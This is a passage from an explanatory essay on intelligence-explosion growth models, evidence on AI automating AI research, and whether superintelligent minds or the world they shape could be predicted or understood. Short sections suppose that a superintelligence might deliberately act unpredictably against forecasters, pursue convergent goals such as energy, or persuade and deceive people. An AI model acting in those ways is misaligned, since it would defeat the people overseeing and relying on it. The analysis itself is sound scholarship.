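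The third premise produces the explosion. Chalmers supports it by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, its successor must then improve on it by at least 10%, and after 25 generations the machines are more than ten times as intelligent as the first. The series that stalled at 21% violates this assumption at its second step.

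This makes the argument valid but turns the main question into an empirical one. A designer who is 10% more intelligent may not produce 10% better designs if the remaining problems are more than 10% harder, or if progress depends on something other than intelligence.

### A model with a threshold

Economists already had a model of research in which ideas get harder to find, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Several groups have since adapted it to AI. Let S be the capability of AI systems and E the amount of research effort. Then

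dS/dt = c E^λ S^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If S doubles and effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β.

While people do the research, E can grow only as fast as laboratories hire. If AI does all the research, better AI means more research effort, and the simplest assumption is that E is proportional to S. Putting this into the equation and dividing by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes one year.

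| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | Infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years | Growth stays exponential |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | Growth keeps slowing but never stops |

The threshold is zero, and the long-run difference between the two sides of it is very large. But the first ten doublings, which multiply capability by about a thousand, take six years if the loop sustains itself and twenty if it doesn't, so even a loop that fails to sustain itself could transform the world within a generation.

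Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this model using estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of researchers publishing in each. The estimates averaged 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

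With the same numbers, the model reaches infinity about two months after that, so it must become unreliable before then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

The estimate is uncertain well before that point. To cross the threshold, the ratio λ/β must be greater than 1. The central estimates for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In Jones's model, λ is normally at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last instead of 76%.

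E may also not grow in proportion to S. If S measures efficiency, the assumption is sound, because a laboratory that halves the cost of running its AI can run twice as many copies. But this only adds researchers of the same quality, and Ord says the result is better described as an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. If S measures intelligence, the assumption is uncertain, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it takes to match a brilliant one. The feedback could be stronger than the model assumes, since a crowd of mediocre researchers may never replace one genius.

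Ord's main objection is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, whereas a new AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next. He calls the time taken by one round of feedback the generation time. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. In an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AIs running on computer chips work on making chips faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one because the AIs now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

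No laboratory could keep halving the time it takes to design and manufacture a chip indefinitely. If a generation can never take less than a week, there are at most about 52 generations a year, and 52 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI cuts the generation time from human towards machine speed, continue for a while as a much steeper exponential, and then level off near some limit.

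### Harder ideas, slow experiments and the need for cooperation

The oldest objection is about β. Hanson argued in 1998 that people usually make the easy improvements first, and that improving intelligence should be no exception. Smarter designers would be better at finding improvements, but fewer easy ones would remain, so progress might not speed up.

Yudkowsky replied to this line of argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He pointed out that the record of diminishing returns comes from researchers whose brains stayed the same while their problems got harder, so it doesn't show what happens when the researchers improve too. For evidence about improving brains, he turned to human evolution. Natural selection, which has no foresight, made human brains three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, apparently without diminishing returns.

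He is right that the research record leaves this out. The evolutionary evidence is weaker, because much of what separates people from chimpanzees is knowledge that human societies have accumulated since brains stopped growing. It also comes from a single case, and natural selection did not get better at designing brains as they improved.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. He points to diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits, and argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength.

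Ord responds to the chess example by pointing out that chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds that one player beats another. If a program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Whether progress in chess is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is equally a problem for Chalmers, whose "proportionate" increase also needs a scale.

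The philosopher Max More objected in 1998 that intelligence alone does not produce technology. Superintelligent machines would still have to run experiments, which take time, and would need the cooperation of slow-moving people and institutions. The strength of this objection depends on what the machines are trying to improve, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) helps to work out how.

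Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. Forethought expects AI to automate these loops in that order, with the earlier ones continuing as the later ones start. In the table, "effective compute" means computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, and Forethought calls its numbers very rough.

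| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates once this loop joins the earlier ones | Additional growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 75% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

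More's objection is strongest for the third loop, where materials have to be mined and buildings put up. It is weakest for software, which is why most of the recent debate is about software. But acceleration could still happen if the software loop failed. Forethought describes a scenario in which software and chip design are not enough, and a slow acceleration begins only when robots can build factories.

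Even software research needs experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers would soon have to wait their turn. They could learn to get more out of small experiments, but some ideas work only at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI laboratories knows whether experiments have to grow that much.

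Some evidence already supports the other half of More's objection. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, a figure Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

### How much AI research AI does

The model's threshold applies only after AI has taken over the research. Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of how close it is to that point. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Favaro and Wright report the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

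Anthropic made this measurement of itself and used its own models to rate the work, which is confidential and so hard to give to outside raters. A model may overrate its own contribution. A modest bias would not explain so large a rise, but a change in which tasks people gave to Claude might explain more of it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it launched in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If Claude did that share without taking any human time, and the other 74% went no faster than before, the same staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. On this simple arithmetic, the pace would not double until Claude's share reached half, although in practice Claude also speeds up some of the work that people lead.

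OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Some of OpenAI's own measurements fit the word "intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

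OpenAI's researchers use these agents much more than they used to. A company chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But spending measures input, so it shows only that researchers or their managers expect the agents to be worth the money.

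Outside researchers have tested the quality of the work on a much smaller scale. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, and the original authors rejected both of the papers they produced. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

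The test is demanding because the judges had spent months on the same questions and knew which parts were hard. By contrast, Chan and colleagues describe an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have come out since July. But the agents' failure is informative because they had the engineering skill and still did not produce research that the experts would accept.

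Agents do better when a computer can score the result. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, and contributors made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026) estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, to make training another 1% faster. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about a 4% improvement at that rate. The Decoder reports that the agents have so far made only small contributions.

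Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach. Running it for longer then adds little, and people still have to pick the apples at the top until somebody builds a taller robot. If this comparison holds, a burst of improvements just after a new model arrives is weak evidence that the improvements will continue.

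Judgement about what to try next is harder to test, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares Claude's research decisions with those of Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If that holds outside Anthropic, the agents' weakness in open-ended research may not last long.

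### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine measurements like these into one test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. Automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because progress could still slow down if diminishing returns were steep enough.

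Their test multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first number is the return to research, which is the λ/β of the simpler model. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1. The second is how much capability improves when algorithms do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much more research gets done when the index rises by one point, and there is hardly any direct evidence for it.

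The authors therefore calculate that this last number would have to be about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point.

They compare this with a rough estimate of the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, less than the 15% the loop needs. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

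In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each point of progress on these figures leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. Each further gain is smaller, and the total approaches 2.3 times the original point. AI could therefore more than double the effect of new chips and new researchers without causing an intelligence explosion.

The fourfold gain is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4% per point. Research as a whole also speeds up less than employees' own work does, because much of research is waiting for experiments to run.

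Other inputs could move the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Changing that figure alone roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. A fourfold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. The conclusion that the loop falls short is reasonable on Cunningham and colleagues' preferred numbers, but a single better measurement could change it.

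Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to get stronger as models improve, but they also describe ways in which an acceleration could begin and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that one free, training becomes only twice as efficient. An acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as software and parts of mathematics, and have little effect on the rest of the economy. Two of them wrote in a research note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular obstacle is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

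Chan and colleagues go further, and expect AI to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and conclude that the existing evidence, though preliminary and mixed, is consistent with one. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

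Part of their case is the size of the workforce that would become available. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The comparison assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it doesn't account for whether so many researchers would have enough computers for their experiments.

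The two September papers agree that the threshold has not been crossed, but they are not independent. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues when they write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold and are probably approaching it. The first claim rests on the rough calculation above. The second is a forecast based on how fast AI is taking over research tasks, and progress may not speed up accordingly.

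Forecasters have to some extent treated whether AI progress will speed up and whether AI can build its own successor as separate questions. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Clark's estimate could be right even if the lower ones are too, since a system might build its successor but not much faster than people would have.

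Both groups of researchers ask for much the same missing data, namely how AI companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much more research a better model makes possible. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both employ some of that paper's authors, already have much of the information.

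## What can be predicted about minds smarter than ours

After an intelligence explosion, the smartest minds would no longer be human. Believers in a prediction horizon think this limits what anyone can know in advance about the world afterward. The strong form of the claim is that nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it.

### The opaque wall and the chess computer

Vinge found it hard to predict minds smarter than ours when he wrote fiction. He once attempted something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference website that Yudkowsky wrote for, includes this recollection. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge reported that other writers of technically careful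 science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future".

This is weak evidence about what people can know, since a forecaster may need only a rough outcome, not the scenes and dialogue a novelist needs. Yudkowsky's Deep Blue example is a better argument for the strong claim. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it does by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they cannot have known its moves in advance.

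The argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting every move. A club player can predict quite a few of Deep Blue's moves, such as when it has only one legal way out of check. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that people predict the moves without a machine's help, because anyone with a second copy of the program could run it to see the moves. The argument also does not apply to games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, so no machine can improve on it.

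### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky attributed the strong claim to Vinge and did not adopt it. A year later, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he described being driven to the airport by a friend. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn would be different.

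Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's term for our state of mind when we try to predict what a system smarter than us will do. As the system becomes more capable, we become less sure of its next action but more sure of the final result.

In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If one player's rating is D points below another's, the standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. The expected score is 50% for equal players, 9% at a gap of 400 points, about 1% at 800 and 0.1% at 1,200. A player rated 1,600 who faces one rated 2,400 can therefore be nearly certain of losing, but cannot name the moves that will bring about the loss, because a player who could name them would have a higher rating.

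Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that this confidence does not come from knowing the moves. Suppose a spectator gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5% chance, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same chances. The spectator has the same beliefs about both programs' next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

The spectator also concludes that an unexpected move is good if Deep Blue played it, but a blunder if RandomBlue did. A spectator with unlimited computing power would not need to judge a move by who played it, because working through every line of play would settle both the move and the result.

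The spectator does need to know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. Both are easy to know in chess, where programmers choose the goal and ratings summarise a long record of games. A superintelligence would have no comparable record when it first appeared, and its makers might be wrong about its goals.

We can predict some things about a smarter mind without knowing its goal. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They could guess that its metal pipes have to keep their shape and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the machine is for. Such guesses are possible because very different goals call for some of the same means, such as energy. Alignment researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. But if we knew that a superintelligence would seek energy, we would still know little about how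 it would use that energy.

How much people can foresee also depends on the setting. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a beginner playing a strong chess program. The beginner can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't tip the board over. People understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. They understand human psychology much less well, so they have less reason to think they could list all the ways a smarter mind might persuade or deceive them.

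### What the impossibility proofs cover

Two results in computer science seem to support the strong claim. The more rigorous one is in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that a computer program can generate, and measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

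For any predictor, Legg constructs a binary sequence that it gets wrong at every step, because each digit is the opposite of the one it predicts. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n is enough. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor gives the lower probability. The lower limit holds even for predictors with unlimited data and computing time, so real ones can't do better.

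The theorem is about predictors that succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. It looks a lot like the strong claim, with complexity in place of intelligence, but Legg also proves that a trivial predictor can succeed on some sequences of any complexity. For example, a million random digits followed by endless zeros form a very complex sequence, but a program that always guesses zero will be right about every digit after the first million.

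Complexity is also different from intelligence. A long list of coin tosses is complex but not intelligent. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line to the end would be short, but it would need far more computing time than anyone could supply. Legg notes that similar theorems hold for measures that count computing time, so a forecaster trying to cover everything a very fast mind might do would have to be about as fast. This doesn't show how much a slower forecaster could get right.

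The theorem would matter most if a superintelligence tried to be unpredictable. If it could simulate the people forecasting its behaviour, it could do the opposite of whatever they expected. However, this would get in the way of its other goals, just as a chess player who avoided every move the opponent expected would have to give up the best move whenever the opponent expected it.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

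The argument works only if the person predicts all the decisions, in every field and without mechanical help. Someone who predicts a tenth of them correctly has not matched the superintelligence, so there is no contradiction. Yampolskiy accordingly claims only that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He says that people may still do better than chance, and spends much of the paper on things they might be able to predict. Neither proof supports the step from "nobody can predict everything" to the strong claim that "nobody can predict anything".

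Yampolskiy's survey includes a case where a system's large-scale behaviour was much easier to predict than its details. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In some of them, the only way to find out what each cell will do is to run the whole process. Even so, Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems without tracking the details.

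Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, but his proof is not enough to show this. A safety guarantee only has to rule out certain outcomes, and an engineer might be able to do that without foreseeing every action, just as a beginner can know that a chess program will make only legal moves without knowing which ones. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. Engineers can still prove such things about individual programs, especially ones they designed to make such proofs possible. No one knows whether this could be done for a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy may well be right to be pessimistic.

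### The replies of 1998

Most of the philosophical objections to the wall date from 1998, when Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did so, Vinge responded, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. The comments by Bostrom, Chislenko and More quoted earlier come from the same exchange.

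The physicist Michael Nielsen took prediction to mean giving different probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. By this standard, the future is completely unpredictable only if every possibility seems equally likely. Ruling out even one possibility therefore allows some prediction. If someone eliminates one of four equally likely futures, the probability of each of the others rises from 25% to about 33%.

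Nielsen thought that physics and computer science could rule out many of the things a smarter mind might be imagined to do. Under special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no mind will manage it. In 1982, researchers used only physics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so existing theories may imply other limits that no one has found yet. Computer scientists have also proved that even a quantum computer cannot solve certain problems efficiently.

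AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball as a more everyday example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million, to a couple of centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict its path for more than about twelve bounces. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by only four bounces.

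Limits like these apply to superintelligences as much as to people, so predictions based on them are the safest available, but they are not very informative. Nielsen said he did not know how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

Bostrom argued that people would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence their values. With very advanced technology, those values would determine what the world looked like. To forecast this, one would need to work out which values the world's most influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence was built. There might be only a few plausible sets of values, each moving the world towards its own end state. He also expected superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several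 competing agents, one could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour.

The weak point in this argument is Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He gave little attention to how likely such a mistake was. If it is likely, knowing the creators' values helps a forecaster much less. Even if the superintelligence did share those values, as Bostrom acknowledged, it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter would satisfy them best, or to imagine what living there would be like. His economic argument assumes less, because companies and states with quite different aims still respond to prices and scarcity in similar ways.

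Hanson rejected the image of a wall. He saw no sharp horizon, and wrote that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual." If he is right, forecasts get worse further into the future, but better methods and more information still improve them, whereas any effort to see past a wall would be wasted.

Sandberg thought the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity was harmful as well as wrong. He complained that people often used it to end discussions, and compared them to believers who do the same by calling something the will of God. He also thought it encouraged people to feel helpless. Hanson added that some of Vinge's fans rebuked others for even trying to analyse the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

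Vinge retreated only partway, to what he called the mild form of his claim. It held that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and that such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He wrote that if the transition turned out to be slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. He also sketched such a mind. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would draw on a vast amount of processing outside its awareness.

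This was less of a change than it might seem, since his 1993 essay had already offered advice on how to make the "best guesses about the post-Singularity world". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, answered that it was hard to object much to the new wording, then discussed how soon and how fast the change would come. Vinge replied on the mailing list that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. But he never quite gave up the strong version. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he held the event horizon view more firmly than most people, and compared humans to goldfish.

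His new wording also changed the subject from prediction to understanding. People can understand how a pinball moves without being able to predict where it will go, and a weak chess player can predict a defeat without understanding the moves that cause it. So unenhanced humans could predict the outline of the world after the Singularity fairly well and still not understand it.

### How well people have forecast AI

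Nobody can yet check forecasts about life after superintelligence, but people have long forecast the progress of AI, and their record is poor. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was too early. Vinge knew of this pattern and cited the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge gave exact dates so that nobody could accuse him of always placing the event thirty years ahead.

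More recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

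Current forecasts also differ widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In July 2026, the community estimate for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting website Metaculus was October 2032.

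Different definitions explain part of this gap of fifteen years or more. The institute's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus uses different criteria, and its forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI as early as August 2028. So the two groups may disagree more about what to call AI at each stage than about how it will develop.

The failed forecasts in this record were about what human researchers would build and when, and no superintelligence existed to make that difficult to predict. Their failure is therefore not evidence that superintelligence creates a prediction horizon. If it showed a horizon at all, that horizon would have to lie well before the arrival of smarter minds.

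A horizon in principle also requires that no evidence or method could help. A run of bad forecasts shows only that particular people did badly with the information they had. If their errors are mostly in one direction, other forecasters can correct for that. Disagreement doesn't prove the future unknowable either, since one of the conflicting forecasts may be close. The limit on predicting pinball is a limit in principle because it follows from how the ball moves, and it would hold even if nobody had ever tried to predict a game. Neither Vinge nor Yampolskiy has derived a comparable limit for the general outcome of a superintelligence's actions.

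The record is still a good reason to distrust detailed predictions about a world with superintelligence, including Bostrom's. Forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, and they can't yet do that for minds smarter than people in every field.

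## The argument that unenhanced people could not understand the world

People can predict something without understanding it, or the reverse. So even a perfect forecast of what superintelligences will do would not mean that anyone understood it, and poor forecasts do not show that nobody could.

To understand something here means to grasp why it is so and to be able to work with the reasons. Someone who understands a suspension bridge can work out what will happen if a cable snaps, while someone who merely knows that the bridge is safe cannot. In 1998 Bostrom described a different gap in understanding, in which people might know that future minds would live in extreme bliss but have no idea what such bliss feels like. In that sense, he thought, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, although we might still predict much of their behaviour. The argument about unenhanced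 people is about grasping reasons, so it would still matter if nobody cared how a posthuman feels.

### The argument step by step

Writers on the Singularity usually give the argument in a sentence or two. In full, it has six steps:

1. Minds far more capable than any human mind today will come to shape the world.
2. Understanding a world that such minds shape takes capacities close to theirs.
3. The capacities of unenhanced people will stay about where they are now.
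4. So unenhanced people will not understand the world.
5. They will still have to act in it.
6. So they will have to rely on those who do understand it.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, and the other four are premises.

An intelligence explosion would produce the minds in step 1. The best-known support for step 2 is Vinge's goldfish analogy. In his 2008 interview with Orban, he said a goldfish "could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon", and he thought people would be in the same position with minds smarter than their own.

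In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) supports step 3 by describing our brains as "relatively fixed in design" and estimating their capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, or 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He thinks genetic engineering would barely change these figures, and expects machines to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided brains by the end of the century. Kurzweil (2005) draws the conclusion in step 4 in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He asks whether humans will at some point be unable to think fast enough to keep up, and answers, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so."

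Kurzweil's answer is about speed, but more time would not help a goldfish understand an interview. The argument depends on the meaning of "the Singularity", as the table shows.

| Version | Meaning of "the Singularity" | What stops people understanding | Would unlimited time help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Accelerating change | Too much happens too fast | Yes |
| Depth | Intelligence explosion | The ideas are too complex for a human mind to handle well | Partly |
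| In principle | Prediction horizon | Human minds cannot form the concepts at all | No |

Vinge moved between these versions. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, he said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", which is the in-principle version. His milder 1998 wording, "qualitatively less understandable", is a claim about depth and allows for partial understanding. Chislenko had speed in mind when he predicted growth that would outrun the "analytical and participatory abilities of non-augmented humans".

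### Too fast to follow

The speed version of the argument requires only arithmetic. Suppose a scientific field's output doubles every year, and a researcher who reads all of it in the first year keeps reading the same amount each year. She reads half of the new output in the second year and a quarter in the third. After n doublings she reads 1/2ⁿ of that year's output, which is less than a thousandth after ten doublings. If the first year's output is one unit, she has by then read 11 of 2,047 units, or about 0.5% of the total.

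She could read summaries instead, but each page of summary would have to condense twice as many pages as the year before to cover the whole field, and she would depend on whoever decided what to leave out.

The doubling time affects only how soon this happens. A field that doubles every 15 years reaches the same point in 150 years, without any mind smarter than a human. This helps explain how Chislenko could write in 1998 that for most people "this Singularity point has already arrived". He expected the future mix of people and machines to be about as confusing to them as the present one, but to change faster.

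A one-time enhancement would only delay this problem. If the researcher could read a thousand times faster, she could keep up for ten more doublings before falling behind again. Sharing the reading among all 8 billion people on Earth, with no duplication, would gain about 33 doublings. Someone could keep up indefinitely only if their capacity also kept doubling, as Kurzweil expects it will for people who merge with machines. The speed version of the argument therefore applies to anyone whose capacity stays fixed, including people who enhance themselves once and then stop.

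In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds, the insiders, living on ever faster computers while biological humans, the outsiders, watch. For a while, the outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, "with an increasing lag". Suppose the insiders live a thousand times faster than people do. Outsiders replaying the recording at human speed would then need a year to watch the first nine hours or so, and by that time the insiders would have lived another 999 years. The outsiders might understand what they had watched perfectly well, as historians understand the past, and still have no idea what was happening among the insiders at that moment.

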